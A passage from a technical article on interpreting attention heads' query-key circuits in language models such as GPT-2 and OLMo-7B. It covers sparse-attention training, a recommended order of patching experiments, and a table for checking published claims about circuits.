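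Circuits then became much smaller. Explaining 90 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right letter in a copying task took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. Across several tasks and both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, the average edge depended on 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions. Closed links contribute exactly zero, so finding the heads behind a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours.

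The gates also make the absolute size of a score matter. Adding the same amount to every score opens more gates, although it would have no effect in an ordinary head. A dot product of −4 opens a gate 1.8 per cent of the time, and adding 3 raises this to 27 per cent, even if the softmax weights stay the same. A term that could be ignored when decomposing an ordinary head may therefore determine whether a sparse head reads anything. A query patch has to recompute the gates as well as the softmax.

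Training the sparse model took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo-7B on one H100 GPU. That is far more than the patching budget above, so it makes sense only for a model that researchers will study repeatedly. A greater difficulty is that the result describes the sparse model rather than the original. On two tasks in GPT-2, the most important heads in the two versions overlapped by 40 to 50 per cent. Individual attention links overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, since they hoped training would reorganise the model into simpler circuits.

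An example from Draye and colleagues gives reason for caution about the details. When their sparse model completed "The opposite of 'large' is", five pairs of query and key positions carried most of the influence from "large" to "small". The keys contained features for both "opposite" and "large". Draye and colleagues describe this as agreeing with Kamath and colleagues, who had found the "opposite" features on the query side in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both models seem to use the information to direct attention, but on different sides of the query-key match. Researchers can therefore use a sparse model to form hypotheses about the original model, but they still need to test each one by patching the original.

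### An order of work

For a behaviour with usable prompt pairs, these steps put the cheap procedures first and use the expensive ones only where they matter:

1. Write down what the query and the key are supposed to carry, along with at least one rival account that predicts different attention. Build pairs that separate the two, and check that the model performs the task on both prompts of each pair.
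2. Set some prompts aside. Skip every site that is identical in the two runs, and count what remains. If exhaustive patching is affordable, do it and go to step 4.
3. Otherwise, estimate all queries and keys with the softmax correction. Rank them by the average absolute estimate, as Kramár and colleagues do, so that positive effects on some prompts don't cancel negative ones on others. Patch the top of the list exactly, and use random subsets to bound what the list missed.
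4. In the heads that remain, patch the query, the keys and both together, with the values fixed. Record the gap between the competing scores, the attention weights and the output.
5. Path patch earlier components into the important queries and keys, singly and in groups.
6. Decompose the difference between the scores of the competing tokens. Then change the largest features in the query or key alone, to see whether the attention follows.
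7. Repeat the decisive patches on the prompts set aside, and look at the same heads on ordinary text.

If nobody can write a natural counterpart to the text, the decomposition has to come first. Luger and colleagues worked in this order on the Zambia passage, where the feature they found suggested which word to replace.

### Checks for a published claim

Papers often state more about a QK circuit than their experiments test. A reader can compare the wording of the claim with the intervention behind it:

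| Published claim | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| The head attends to this token because of its query | A patch of the query alone, with the same keys and values, and a donor that changes only the property in question |
| These heads control the answer | An effect on the output from unscaled donor activations, larger than that of equally many other heads |
| These are all the heads involved | A bound on missed sites, and patches of groups as well as single heads |
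| This feature causes the attention | Its contribution to the difference between two scores, and an intervention that leaves the values alone |
| This direction carries the variable | A comparison with patching the whole query or key, and prompts on which rival variables disagree |
| This is a head for a certain task | Its behaviour on a broad sample of text, including how often it does something else |

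Readers should check what a paper means by "activation", which can refer to a query, an attention pattern or a head's entire output and is sometimes specified only in the appendix or the code. They should also look for the direction of the patch, any scaling factor, and whether the researchers chose the heads and measured their effect on the same prompts.

For learned directions, Tanyel and Ayvaz provide a rough numerical check. A token with a small attention weight a gets a large one only after its score rises by about log(1/a). In the toy head, B has a weight of 0.0025, so its score must rise by about 6. If patching the whole query raises the score by 1 and patching the learned direction raises it by 8, the head's attention shifts to B only in the second case. That shift is an artifact of the patch unless the rest of the query carries a known signal in the opposite direction.
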